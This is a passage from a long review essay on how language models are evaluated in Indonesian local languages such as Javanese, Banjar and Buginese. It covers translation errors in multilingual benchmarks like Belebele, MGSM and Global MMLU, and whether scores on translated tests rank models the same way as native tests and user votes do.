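Scores on the open task are very low, and strict matching with the reference answer may reject a correct answer written in Indonesian or in a different Javanese spelling. The older Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 26.8% in Javanese, well above its successor's 16.5%, which suggests that scores depend on how a model phrases its answers as well as on what it knows. As a check, Aji and Cohn had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the answers from 1 to 5, and the pattern across languages was similar. But they divided these grades by five, so even a completely wrong answer earned 0.2.

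### Why Banjar and Musi do well

A language that is easy for models in one task tends to be easy in the others, but how easy it is doesn't follow the number of speakers. Banjar (also called Banjarese) and Buginese have about 4 million speakers each, but models do well in Banjar and badly in Buginese. They also do well in Musi, with 3 million speakers, and worse in Madurese, with 17 million by Aji and Cohn's count.

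The most likely reason is that these languages are close to Indonesian, which is a form of Malay. Banjar belongs to the Malay group, and Winata and colleagues put its lexical similarity with Indonesian at 73%. Musi is also known as Palembang Malay. Betawi, another language that models handle well in LoraxBench, closely resembles Indonesian and often appears in Indonesian slang on social media.

Fadli and colleagues found the same effect within languages. They measured how many sequences of characters each local sentence shared with its Indonesian counterpart, then allowed for differences in difficulty between sentences and between languages. On NusaX, each standard deviation of additional overlap raised Jev's odds of a correct answer by 39%, enough to lift a 75% chance to about 81%. The effect also appeared in two other sets of translated sentences, one for sentiment and one for emotion.

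Similarity to Indonesian can't be the whole explanation, because Javanese is less similar to it than Banjar is, yet models do very well in Javanese. Javanese has far more text online than the other local languages, though little for its number of speakers. To do well in a language, models therefore seem to need either a fair amount of text in it or plenty in a close relative, and Buginese has neither. *MATH-IDN* (Xiao, 2026) also found large gaps on maths problems in Indonesian local languages, particularly Buginese.

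A good score in Banjar may thus mean that the model treats Banjar as oddly spelt Indonesian. This helps a Banjar speaker when the words are similar, but does little when they aren't. For languages less similar to Indonesian, translating the text into Indonesian first can help. When Fadli and colleagues did this with NLLB-200, Jev's accuracy in Buginese rose by 12 points, a third of the gain from using the human-written Indonesian original. But machine translation lowered accuracy in 6 of the 13 cases, mostly because Jev already understood those languages and translation added errors.

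### Casual and polite Javanese

A register is a form of a language tied to a level of politeness. Javanese speakers use Ngoko with friends and Krama with strangers, elders and people of higher status. Farhansyah, Darmawan and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Understand Honorific Systems in Javanese?*, collected 4,024 sentences from dictionaries and textbooks and labelled them with four levels, including two refined forms. One of their examples begins with a woman who is about to buy sugar:

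| English | Ngoko (casual) | Krama (polite) | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs Haiti | *Bu Haiti* | *Bu Haiti* | *Bu Haiti* |
| will | *arep* | *badhe* | *akan* |
| buy | *tuku* | *tumbas* | *membeli* |
| sugar | *gula* | *gendhis* | *gula* |
| twenty-five | *selawe* | *selangkung* | *dua puluh lima* |
| kilos | *kilo* | *kilo* | *kilo* |

Apart from the woman's name, the casual (Ngoko) and polite (Krama) versions share only the word for kilo, so a model could know the casual words well and still fail to understand the polite version.

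LoraxBench uses Ngoko and Krama for Javanese, Loma and Lemes for Sundanese, and Enja'Iya and Engghi Ethen for Madurese. About 59% of the distinct words in its Krama text also occur in its Ngoko text. The overlap is 71% in Sundanese and 50% in Madurese.

Aji and Cohn write that all models handled casual Javanese better in all tasks. Their tables are less uniform. They contain 124 comparisons between the two registers, and the casual version is ahead in 100, the polite version in 21, and the scores are equal in three. Many of the exceptions come from small models that were close to guessing, but Gemini 2.5 Flash also did slightly better in Krama in three of the six tasks:

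| Task | Qwen 2.5 7B, casual | Qwen 2.5 7B, polite | Gemini 2.5 Flash, casual | Gemini 2.5 Flash, polite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 60.0% | 54.0% | 91.8% | 90.4% |
| Language inference | 64.7% | 54.2% | 83.1% | 81.3% |
| Cultural questions | 48.6% | 46.1% | 77.3% | 78.4% |
| Reading comprehension | 62.4% | 59.2% | 74.1% | 74.2% |
| Open questions | 7.2% | 7.3% | 16.5% | 15.5% |
| Translation (not a percentage) | 60.4 | 54.1 | 85.5 | 86.0 |

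Krama therefore seriously hinders Qwen, a small open model, but hardly affects Gemini. These tasks mostly test whether a model can read Krama. Writing it is harder because the model has to choose the right level for the person it is addressing. Farhansyah and colleagues report that models struggled with most levels and favoured some over others.

Aji and Cohn attribute the difficulty of Krama to a lack of text. Aji and colleagues say text is scarce because people increasingly use Indonesian in formal situations, while families who move to the cities pass on only Ngoko. Vocabulary may matter too. Farhansyah and colleagues found that, by one statistical measure of difference in word choice between texts, Krama is further from Indonesian (1.72) than Ngoko is (1.48). In the example above, Ngoko and Indonesian have the same word for sugar.

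The earlier experiment with language-identification programs doesn't show that Ngoko is easier, though Aji and Cohn also cite it as evidence. The best program recognised 90% of the Krama sentences, a higher share than for any of the casual dialects. Recognising a language is also a different skill from understanding it, and a distinctive vocabulary may even make a language easier to recognise.

Aji and Cohn found no consistent difference between registers for Sundanese and Madurese. In translation, though, 18 of 20 models scored higher on the polite version in each language. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored 78.6 on casual Sundanese and 88.2 on polite Sundanese. But on the cultural questions, 14 of the 20 models did better in casual Sundanese.

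If models had only seen less of one register, they should do worse with it in every task, so the reversal may come from differences between the translations. The translation score depends on how closely the model's output matches the original Indonesian sentence, so a model loses points when the translator paraphrased freely. In the one Sundanese example that Aji and Cohn print, the polite version has "his soldiers", as the Indonesian does, while the casual version has only "troops". One sentence is weak evidence, but any parallel test compares translations as well as languages.

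### How close the translations are to Indonesian

Aji and Cohn consider the risk of translationese minimal because expert translators worked between closely related languages. But translators working between related languages can also easily leave an Indonesian word in place. Fadli and colleagues warn that translated sentences may be closer to Indonesian than what people would write themselves. If so, scores on LoraxBench and NusaX overstate how well models would handle real Buginese or Madurese messages.

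Winata and colleagues examined 100 corrected translations in each of three languages and found that checkers had replaced leftover Indonesian words in 55 of the Sundanese translations, 22 of the Balinese and 10 of the Javanese. But Sundanese speakers regularly mix Indonesian into their speech, so the corrections may have made the text purer than everyday Sundanese, and therefore harder for a model. The direction of the overall error isn't clear, and only a comparison with spontaneously written texts could settle it.

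Native speakers' scores on the translated questions would also help explain the models' low scores. People scored about 95% on COPAL-ID in Indonesian, but Aji and Cohn give no human score for any local version. If Buginese speakers also scored 95%, the models' low scores would clearly be due to the models. If they scored 80%, the translations would account for part of the drop in the models' scores.

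### Local languages without local culture

Translating the questions from Indonesian keeps out American law and holidays but doesn't add the culture of each local language. Aji and Cohn left out questions tied to a single province or to Jakarta, so a model could answer every cultural question correctly in Minangkabau without knowing who pays whom at a Minangkabau wedding.

LoraxBench therefore gives good evidence that models lose accuracy when the language changes, but it can't show how much they know about each language's speakers. Aji and Cohn acknowledge that their questions may miss cultural details specific to each language. The benchmark includes Sasak and Ambonese Malay, from regions that IndoMMLU's local subjects leave out, but no language from Papua, the province with the most languages.

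A smaller parallel test could keep the local content by translating each province's questions only into a language spoken there, instead of translating one set into 20 languages. IndoCulture's West Sumatran questions come to about 900 sentences, so a Minangkabau version would cost about $1,000 at Aji and Cohn's rates. A team could then compare scores in Minangkabau and Indonesian question by question, on subjects that matter in West Sumatra, but could not compare them directly with scores from Bali or Aceh.

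## Inspections of translated questions

A low score on a translated test can result from a weak model or a bad translation, and the score alone doesn't show which. More than half of the dataset–language pairs in the audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues use translated questions, so this problem is common. Several teams have therefore read the translated questions and found three kinds of fault.

*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistranslated question in the Icelandic version of Belebele. The options are all countries or similar places, and the right answer is Turkey, but the Icelandic text uses *kalkúnn*, the word for the bird.

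Other translations keep the meaning but sound unnatural. *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks* (Plaza, Melero and colleagues, 2024) lists *¿cuántos peniques hacen una libra?*, a word-for-word translation of "How many pence make a pound?", among ungrammatical literal translations.

The third fault is content that is foreign to the reader, which even a perfect translation can't fix. ARC, the set of American school science questions, includes one about why Nevada gets so little rain. Ingimundarson and colleagues doubt that this is sensible to ask in Icelandic.

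### How one bad translation changes the answer

MGSM consists of 250 English maths problems that professionals translated into ten languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) reports errors in these translations. One English problem asks how many girls are not in the girl scouts, but the German version asks how many are, so a model that correctly solves the German version will be marked wrong. In another problem, an orange that costs "5 less" than a watermelon costs "5 times less" in German. One translation changed Tuesday to Thursday, but most models inferred the intended meaning and solved the problem.

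Barth and Rehm (2025) point out in *Multilingual European Language Models* that one mistranslated option is enough to change a multiple-choice question. Plaza and colleagues give an example about an English landscape painter. Microsoft's Azure Translator turned the right answer, John Constable, into "Juan Alguacil" (an *alguacil* is a kind of constable) but left the other three names unchanged, and GPT-4 incorrectly chose Joshua Reynolds.

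A bad translation can also give the answer away. Plaza and colleagues found Spanish questions with feminine wording and masculine options, or the reverse. If only one option agrees with the question, a model can pick it on grammar alone. A model can also rule out blank options. The Icelandic question about Turkey may even reward the wrong skill, because a model that works through English can connect the bird with the country, but an Icelander who knows no English can't.

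The instructions can also contain errors. *BHASA* (2023), the forerunner of SEA-HELM, uses XCOPA, a professionally translated test in which each question asks for either the cause or the effect of an event. Four of the 500 Indonesian questions asked for the effect when they should have asked for the cause. In Thai, all 250 cause questions had this error. The XCOPA paper had reported almost perfect agreement between annotators, and the BHASA team knew of no earlier study that mentioned the problem.

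### From 2024 to 2026: Spanish, Icelandic and the EU20 suite

Plaza and colleagues were among the first to measure how much translation errors lower a model's score. They translated 1,194 MMLU questions on philosophy, American foreign policy and miscellaneous subjects into Spanish, once with Azure and once with ChatGPT, and gave GPT-4 the originals and both translations. Two experts then examined the questions that GPT-4 had answered correctly in English but not in Spanish.

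There were 69 such questions in the Azure version, and 59 of them had translation problems. After the experts corrected these, GPT-4 answered 34 of the 69 correctly. GPT-4 had originally made 93 mistakes in English and 141 in Spanish, a gap of 4 percentage points, so the corrections would reduce the gap to about 1.2 points. That is probably too optimistic, because the team retested only questions that GPT-4 had failed, and some of the new answers may have been correct by chance. ChatGPT's translations were better. Only 25 of the 57 such questions in its version had translation problems, and GPT-4 answered about a quarter of the 57 correctly after the corrections. Both the model and the translation tools are now old, but later studies have found similar errors.

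Ingimundarson and colleagues examined samples from 12 Icelandic tests, usually 10% of a test, up to 250 questions. Three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics, labelled each question as valid, flawed or severely flawed. In HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a short text, none of the three found a valid question in a sample of 250. One machine-translated ARC question consisted only of the Icelandic word for "gases", repeated 399 times.

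The researchers knew which tests were machine-translated, and this may have made them stricter. They often disagreed about how serious a flaw was, and they did not measure whether the flaws change the ranking of models.

The EU20 suite consists of five English tests that the translation service DeepL translated into 20 European languages. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (Thellmann, Stadler and Färber, 2026) checked the quality of these translations automatically, using three language models to mark errors. An error counted if at least two of the models agreed on its type. Mistranslations and other errors of meaning affected between 90 and 250 of every 1,000 ARC questions, depending on the language. In HellaSwag, the figure reached 744 in Latvian. Most of these errors were serious enough to impair the meaning.

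Three of the tests appear in both studies:

| Test | EU20: no errors, according to language models | Icelandic: valid, according to native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 72.6% | 55% and 20% (two translations) |
| MMLU | 66.3% | under 10% |
| HellaSwag | 19.3% | 0% |

The languages and translations differ, and the Icelandic MMLU sample has only 28 questions, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. Still, HellaSwag comes last in both. Its texts are long, and its options are often sentence fragments, which may have confused DeepL. Of the 10,042 HellaSwag questions, 327 had blank options in at least one language. These questions typically had blanks in only a few of the 20 languages, so the problem affected only about 0.5% of the translated questions.

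Thellmann and colleagues also found that HellaSwag's solved examples, which testers put in the prompt to show the format, came from the test itself. A question can therefore appear in its own prompt together with the answer. With ten examples per prompt and about 10,000 questions, this happens in roughly one prompt in a thousand and raises a score by at most 0.08 points.

Error rates depend heavily on how people look for errors. According to Barth and Rehm, an earlier manual check of EU20 found error rates of up to 2.3%, but it covered only translations with unexpectedly low automatic scores. Automatic scores can also be hard to interpret. In all five languages compared, the program that Thellmann and colleagues used rated DeepL's unedited MMLU translations above those in Global MMLU, which people had translated or edited. DeepL's translations may be better, or the program may score DeepL's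 style more highly.

### When corrections close the gap

On the original MGSM, GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. French is not a low-resource language, so Peter and colleagues looked for other explanations. The usual scoring program was designed for English number formats and misread French ones, such as 2.000 for two thousand. Reading the numbers correctly raised the French score to 90.0%, and correcting the questions raised it to 98.4%. The English score rose to 99.6% because the team also reworded 22 ambiguous or faulty English questions. Together, these changes reduced the gap between the two languages from 17.6 points to 1.2.

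The method makes some of this improvement inevitable. When most strong models failed a question, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate it again, then repeated this or reworded the question until models could solve it. This removes translation errors, but it could also remove correctly translated questions that are harder in the other language. Still, missing negations and misread numbers are real faults. Smaller models continued to have trouble after the corrections. GPT OSS 20B, an open model, scored 99.6% in English but only 81.2% in Swahili. Bad questions therefore explain almost all of the gap for the strongest models on this test, but not for weaker ones.

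### FLORES in small languages

Belebele's passages come from FLORES. According to *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021), professional reviewers checked the FLORES translations for errors, and each language needed a quality score of at least 90 out of 100. Good translators for small languages were hard to find. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which describes the expansion to 200 languages, names Buginese as one of the hardest cases and reports that such languages took up to 287 days.

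Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Languages Still Left Behind*, had native speakers reassess the first 50 sentences in four languages:

| Language | Correct sentences (of 50) | Sentences with critical errors | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76 |
| Asante Twi (Ghana) | 27 | 0 | 70 |
| South Azerbaijani (Iran) | 12 | 1 | 64 |
| Jinghpaw (Myanmar) | 1 | 13 | 40 |

The original formula for the score was never explained, so the researchers had to devise their own. Under a second formula, based on word counts, Asante Twi reached 94. Each language had only one assessor. The assessor for South Azerbaijani marked 29 sentences for spelling, often because they lacked an invisible character that separates letters, so the language's low score partly reflects a spelling convention. The Jinghpaw result is harder to dismiss. In one English sentence, police ask protesters to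 move back onto the pavement because traffic is building up, but the Jinghpaw version tells people to organise the houses that block the way.

Such errors can mislead developers. Taguchi and colleagues trained a translation model further on Jinghpaw folk tales and other stories. Its score for translating FLORES into English fell from 12.8 to 5.9, while its score on everyday dialogues rose from 17.4 to 22.4. A developer who looked only at FLORES would have rejected the model that was better at translating everyday dialogues.

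In another audit, Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, had native speakers review both public parts of the dataset. They corrected about 20% of the sentences in isiZulu, and 6% to 8% in Northern Sotho and Xitsonga. In Hausa, they corrected 63% of one part but only 7% of the other. The two parts may differ in quality, or the volunteers may have checked one more thoroughly. The Hausa translation turned the American organisation Planned Parenthood into "planned parents", and the reviewers suspected that a machine had produced much of the text.

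Neither audit includes a local language of Indonesia. For Indonesian itself, BHASA's three raters gave 20 of the human FLORES translations an average score of 6 out of 20, while translations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 10 or 11. The sample is tiny and the raters often disagreed, but the result is still a reason to check the Javanese, Sundanese and Buginese sentences before relying on them.

### Translationese can raise or lower scores

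Translationese is harder to count than mistranslation because every sentence may be correct on its own. Traces of English, such as its word order, can make a question harder for a model trained on naturally written text and easier for one trained mostly on English or machine translations.

*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou et al., 2024) compared human and machine translations of the same questions. In French, models generally did better on the human version. In Yoruba, a major Nigerian language with far less text online, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did clearly better on the machine version. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because much of the models' training text in low-resource languages is machine-translated. The comparison doesn't rule out another explanation, that the Yoruba translators wrote harder or less accurate questions. If the first explanation is right, a good score on a machine-translated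 Javanese test could partly reflect a model's familiarity with machine-translated Javanese.

Translations can also use the wrong level of politeness. Taguchi and colleagues' Japanese assessor noticed that FLORES uses the polite register throughout, though its sentences come from written sources that would normally use a neutral one. Translators can't tell from the English originals which register to use. In Javanese, the choice between Ngoko and Krama could affect scores as much as translation quality does.

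### American content in Global MMLU

To find out how much of MMLU depends on local knowledge, Singh and colleagues recruited 200 annotators to label 2,850 of its English questions, 50 from each of 57 subjects. The annotators marked whether answering each question correctly required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect. At least three people labeled each question, and a label counted if at least half of them chose it. The study classifies any question with at least one of these labels as culturally sensitive.

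That was true of 792 questions, or 28%. Of those that required regional knowledge, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. Of those that required cultural knowledge, 86.5% concerned Western culture, mostly that of the United States. The annotators' list of cultures had no entry for Southeast Asia, so they would have had to label an Indonesian custom "other".

The sample gives every subject equal weight, but the full test has 783 miscellaneous questions and only 100 on American foreign policy, so the 28% is not quite the share for MMLU as a whole. The label is also broad. Every sampled question on moral scenarios received it, because the instructions refer to moral standards in the US. Every sampled question on world religions received it too, although a question about Islam would not be foreign to most Indonesians.

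Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models in each language on the full sample, and separately on the culturally agnostic and culturally sensitive questions. Compared with the full-sample rankings, an average of 3.4 models changed rank on the agnostic questions, by a total of 3.7 places, and an average of 5.7 models changed rank on the sensitive questions, by a total of 7.3 places. They conclude that cultural content distorts the rankings.

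However, the sensitive questions would probably have moved the rankings more even if culture made no difference. The agnostic questions make up 72% of the full sample, so their ranking is bound to resemble the overall one. The sensitive group is smaller, which makes its scores noisier. It also has a different mix of subjects, with humanities accounting for 56% of it but only 10% of the agnostic group. A model that is good at history and weak at physics would rise on the sensitive questions whatever country they were about. Comparing the results with random groups of the same sizes and subjects would show how much of the movement is due to culture.

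The effect was small in Indonesian. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept their ranks in both groups, and no model moved more than one place on the sensitive questions. Across the 11 languages that the researchers class as mid-resource, including Indonesian, the total movement was almost the same for both groups (4.7 and 4.9 places). These results give little sign that MMLU's American content changes which model looks best, though it makes MMLU a strange test of knowledge for Indonesians. The results cover only translated questions, so they don't show whether these scores predict scores on native tests.

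### What the remedies leave uncorrected

Post-editing, in which native speakers correct a machine translation, is the cheapest way to remove wrong translations. For the translated part of *Global PIQA* (2025), editors had to confirm that the meaning was correct, that the text sounded natural and that the correct answer was still correct. The last check would have caught the error involving the bird in the Icelandic Belebele. But only one speaker had to approve each question, and some editors initially changed the English to match the faulty translation.

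The result also depends on how much time editors have. For Global MMLU, paid editors changed 38.5% of the machine translations they reviewed, while volunteers working on other languages changed 17.7%. Singh and colleagues warn that the difference probably reflects time and resources more than translation quality.

Checking only the translations that a program flags can miss most of the errors. In *IndicDBBench* (2026), a test of database questions in Indian languages, native speakers found a changed meaning in nearly 40% of the translations that an automatic score had flagged and in 4% to 8% of a random sample of the others. Because the score had flagged so few translations, an estimated 76% to 89% of the errors were in unflagged translations in four of the five languages.

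Post-editing is less effective against unnatural wording, since an editor who starts from a machine's sentence can easily keep its structure. A human translator can start from scratch, but Belebele, FLORES and MGSM all show that human translations need checking too. Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that Belebele's Icelandic translators used machine translation, although the test's creators say nobody did. Barth and Rehm note that making translators follow the original closely keeps questions equally difficult across languages, but may increase translationese.

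Post-editing and human translation don't make foreign content local. Leaving out the culturally sensitive questions removes much of the foreign content, but 45% of the remaining MMLU questions are about science, technology and mathematics, and there are still none about Indonesia.

Some translations also replace foreign references with local ones. People translated and localised the Icelandic version of WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, and Ingimundarson and colleagues found no severely flawed questions in a sample of 109. Automatic replacement is riskier. One Icelandic version of ARC names "Louis Guðmundsson", instead of Louis Pasteur, as the scientist who developed a process for reducing bacteria in milk. That version was still better than a less localised one translated by the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

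Replacing the cultural references in a question doesn't correct a bad translation. In *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?* (2024), researchers used a language model to adapt English questions for speakers of Indonesian and Sundanese. Most errors in the adapted questions came from translation, and the Sundanese questions were far less accurate than the Indonesian ones.

Some questions can't be adapted without changing what they test. Plaza and colleagues found one about the "American multiplication table", an old phrase with no Spanish equivalent that refers to the rapid growth of the US population. Adapting the question about Nevada to East Nusa Tenggara would change the answer as well as the place. Nevada is dry largely because mountains block moist air from the Pacific, while the long dry season in East Nusa Tenggara comes with winds from Australia. The result would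 be a new question, and its score could not be compared with the score on the English original.

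## Scores on translated tests compared with scores on native ones

Reading a translated test shows what is wrong with its questions, but not whether those faults would lead someone to choose the wrong model, because a test with many bad questions can still rank models correctly. To check the ranking, researchers need scores for the same models on translated and native tests, or an independent measure to compare both tests against.

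### Agreement with users' votes

In *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, Wu and colleagues compared how 30 models ranked on eight tests translated from English with how they ranked on Chatbot Arena at the end of 2024. Visitors to the Chatbot Arena website put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site ranks the models by these votes.

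Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. If n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n³ − n)

Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0, and opposite orders give −1. These are some of the results for Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian:

| Test | Content | Origin | Correlation with Arena ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
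| MGSM | School maths | Translated | 0.71 to 0.86 |
| ARC | School science | Translated | 0.74 to 0.82 |
| HellaSwag | Continuing a text | Translated | 0.68 to 0.81 (without Chinese) |
| CMMLU | Chinese exams | Native | 0.68 (Chinese only) |
| Global MMLU | Exam knowledge | Translated | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| MMLU | Exam knowledge | Machine-translated | 0.30 to 0.47 |
| XQuAD | Questions about a passage | Translated | 0.11 to 0.30 |

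Wu and colleagues conclude that local tests match human judgement much better than translated ones. They base this on only one native test in one language, the Chinese test CMMLU, which has a correlation of 0.68 with human judgement, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for the two versions of MMLU. With 30 models, a measured correlation of 0.47 is compatible with a true value from about 0.14 to 0.71, although comparing two tests on the same models is more precise than that range suggests.

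The rest of the table doesn't support a general rule either. In Chinese, the translated maths and science tests matched users' votes better than the native exam did (0.86 and 0.82). HellaSwag also did well, even though reviewers of its Icelandic version found no valid question in a sample of 250. The subject of a test seems to matter more than whether it is a translation. The researchers' explanation is that scientific and mathematical reasoning depends less on language.

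Evidence from other languages mostly agrees with the Chinese comparison. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (Lillepalu and Alumäe, 2025) cites a Korean study in which a native exam test had a correlation of 0.94 with a human ranking of models, compared with 0.86 for translated MMLU. In Basque, *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) found that the tests that agreed best with human rankings included four written in Basque. But native tests can also agree poorly with human judgments. When Lillepalu and Alumäe compared seven native Estonian tests with people's ratings of 12 models, the correlations ranged from 0.86 for school exams down to 0.44 for summaries of news stories.

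*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) found no agreement between users' votes on Arena and scores on INCLUDE, the collection of local exam questions. It tested three open models, each with and without extended reasoning. Across these six configurations, INCLUDE scores had a correlation of −0.26 with Arena ratings but 0.83 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard English knowledge test. Reasoning raised INCLUDE scores a great deal but often did not improve Arena ratings. Six configurations are far too few to distinguish −0.26 from zero. Choosing models of similar strength was sensible, though, because differences in size can make scores on almost any two tests correlate.

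Votes are also an odd measure of local knowledge, because between 30% and 45% of the requests that Wu and colleagues examined were for help with writing. A model could win votes on those requests with fluent Indonesian and little local knowledge.

### Local questions beside translated ones

Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) compared local and translated questions in *MultiLoKo*, a benchmark with 500 questions in each of 31 languages, including Indonesian. They started from the most visited Wikipedia pages in each language and kept topics known only locally or nationally, such as a local radio station or a politician unknown abroad. Native speakers wrote questions with short answers, and two other people had to arrive at the same answers. Translators then put the English questions into the other 30 languages, and the questions from those languages into English.

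The published results come from half the questions, 250 per language, because the researchers hold back the rest. They tested 11 models and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched one on a list. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 34.4% on the local questions.

In some languages, the models scored very differently on translated questions than on local ones. The largest difference was 22 points for GPT-4o, 21 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 17 for Llama 3.1 405B. With 250 questions of each kind, chance would typically produce a difference of eight or nine points in at least one of 30 languages, so these are too large to be due to chance. The differences run in both directions and nearly cancel out, so the average across languages is less than one point for each model.

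The direction of the largest differences is unclear because Hupkes and Bogoychev define a positive difference as a higher score on the local questions in one place and on the translated questions in another.

The difference between scores on translated and native tests doesn't measure local knowledge alone. The translated questions are the same in every language, but the native ones come from different writers, some of whom may have set easier questions. Models had their second-highest average score in Tagalog, and the researchers suspect that the Tagalog questions were simpler. IndoCulture's scores by province may also reflect differences in how hard the questions were.

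The models ranked in the same order on local and translated questions. Hupkes and Bogoychev conclude that a translated test may be adequate for comparing models, but not for estimating how well a model does in a given language or for deciding which languages need work. Using machine translation instead of human translation lowered every model's average score, by 2% to 34% in relative terms, but hardly changed the order of the models (a rank correlation of 0.97).

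The unchanged order calls for caution because it applies to averages over all the languages, so models could still change places in Indonesian alone. Some of the agreement may also have little to do with knowledge. Several conversational models wrote full sentences when told to give only a name or a number, which an exact-match rule counts as wrong. A model that does this will rank low on both translated and native questions. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5 72B scored 19.7%, while the version trained for conversation scored 2.5%.

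### The language of the question

Because the local questions also exist in English, the benchmark can show whether it matters which language a question is in. A question about a Bengali radio station, for example, appears in both Bengali and English. Models are generally better at English, so one might expect English to help. For the strongest models it usually did the opposite:

| Model | Average gain from asking in the local language |
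|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.4 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.1 points |
| GPT-4o | 3.1 points |
| Mixtral 8x22B | −2.2 points |

Hindi was an exception, with better results in English. The researchers left Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of this comparison because it wrote long English answers that their program couldn't read.

Models also got different questions right in each language. Of the questions that the best models answered correctly in at least one of Indonesian and English, they answered only 46% correctly in both, so a model can answer a question correctly in Indonesian and get it wrong in English. GPT-4 also did worse on a small sample of IndoCulture questions after they were translated into English. Scores on a local test translated into English are therefore likely to understate what a strong model can do in the local language.

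### Seven pairs of tests in northern Europe

The most careful study of proxy validity comes from some of the researchers who audited the EU20 translations. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, gave 29 open models a translated test and a native test in the same language. The translated test was always a selection of about 2,800 MMLU questions in DeepL's translation. The native tests came from five languages:

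| Native test | Language | Questions | Source | Culturally sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | Swedish | 545 | University entrance and health licensing exams | 14% |
| INCLUDE | Estonian | 224 | Various exams | 17% |
| Exam-ET | Estonian | 1,614 | National school exams | 45% |
| INCLUDE | Lithuanian | 534 | Various exams | 69% |
| NRK-Quiz | Norwegian | 3,600 | The public broadcaster's quizzes | 86% |
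| DanishCitizenTest | Danish | 668 | Citizenship and residence exams | 95% |
| SwedishFacts | Swedish | 1,292 | Swedish people and events | 98% |

GPT-5.2 labeled which questions were culturally sensitive, using categories adapted from Global MMLU. On a sample of 500 questions, its labels matched the majority judgment of three native speakers 91% of the time. Its errors were mostly in one direction, so the percentages may be slightly too high.

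Skolprov was originally written in Swedish, but little of its content is specific to Sweden. About 62% of its questions come from exams for doctors, dentists, audiologists and pharmacists, and another 23% are about mathematics and physics.

### Counting swapped pairs

Thellmann and colleagues first checked whether each pair of tests ranked the models in the same order. They used Kendall's tau, which looks at every possible pair of models and asks whether both tests put the same one ahead:

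τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose a native test ranks five models A, B, C, D, E, and a translated test ranks them A, C, B, D, E. Five models form ten pairs. Nine are in the same order and one, B and C, is swapped, so τ = (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. Spearman's formula gives 0.9 for the same two rankings, so figures from studies that use different measures aren't directly comparable. (The researchers used a version called tau-b, which also allows for ties.)

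| Native test | τ with translated MMLU | Shared models in the top five | Shared models in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | 0.89 | 5 | 1 |
| Exam-ET | 0.88 | 5 | 2 |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | 0.87 | 5 | 1 |
| NRK-Quiz | 0.85 | 4 | 1 |
| DanishCitizenTest | 0.82 | 3 | 1 |
| INCLUDE, Estonian | 0.72 | 3 | 2 |
| SwedishFacts | 0.51 | 3 | 1 |

Most of these figures look high, but many unrelated tests would also produce high figures. The models range from 0.4 billion to 123 billion parameters and fall into four size groups of seven or eight models. They form 406 pairs, of which 315 combine models from different groups. Suppose models in a larger size group always beat those in a smaller one on both tests, and the order within each group is random. Tau would then average 315 / 406, or about 0.78, even if the two tests had nothing else in common.

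The agreement may be weaker among models of similar size, which people are more likely to need a test to choose between than a model with 1 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. A tau of 0.89 means roughly 22 of the 406 pairs of models are in opposite orders. If all 22 were within the size groups, they would make up almost a quarter of the 91 pairs there.

Skolprov and translated MMLU have the same top five models, but only one model is in the top three on both. Ignoring ties, this is the smallest overlap possible when the top five are the same. The leading models may be too close for either test to separate. In these languages, a translated test can usually produce a reasonable shortlist but is less useful for choosing the best model.

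Thellmann and colleagues also ranked the models on equal numbers of culturally sensitive and culturally agnostic MMLU questions, which avoids the unequal group sizes in Singh and colleagues' comparison. Tau was between 0.91 and 0.94 in every language. American content in MMLU therefore seems to have little effect on the order of the models, though the content MMLU leaves out could still matter.

### Do strong models simply do well everywhere?

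All these correlations may only reflect that a strong model does well on any test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found only positive correlations among major English benchmarks, including tests of subjects as different as maths and coding. Scores on a Swedish spelling test might correlate with scores on translated MMLU for the same reason, even though neither test could replace the other.

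To deal with this, Thellmann and colleagues asked whether the translated score helps to predict the native score once two other facts about a model are known. One is its size. The other is its score on Belebele, the reading test whose questions come with a passage, which stands in for skill in the language. For each pair of tests, they fitted two equations to the 29 models:

1. native score = a + b × log(size) + c × Belebele score
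2. native score = a + b × log(size) + c × Belebele score + d × translated MMLU score

The program fits each equation separately, finding the values of a, b, c and d that best predict the native scores. R-squared is the share of the variation in native scores that an equation accounts for. An R-squared of 0 means the equation does no better than predicting the average score for every model, and 1 means every prediction is exact. The rise in R-squared from the first equation to the second is the additional share of the variation accounted for by including the translated test.

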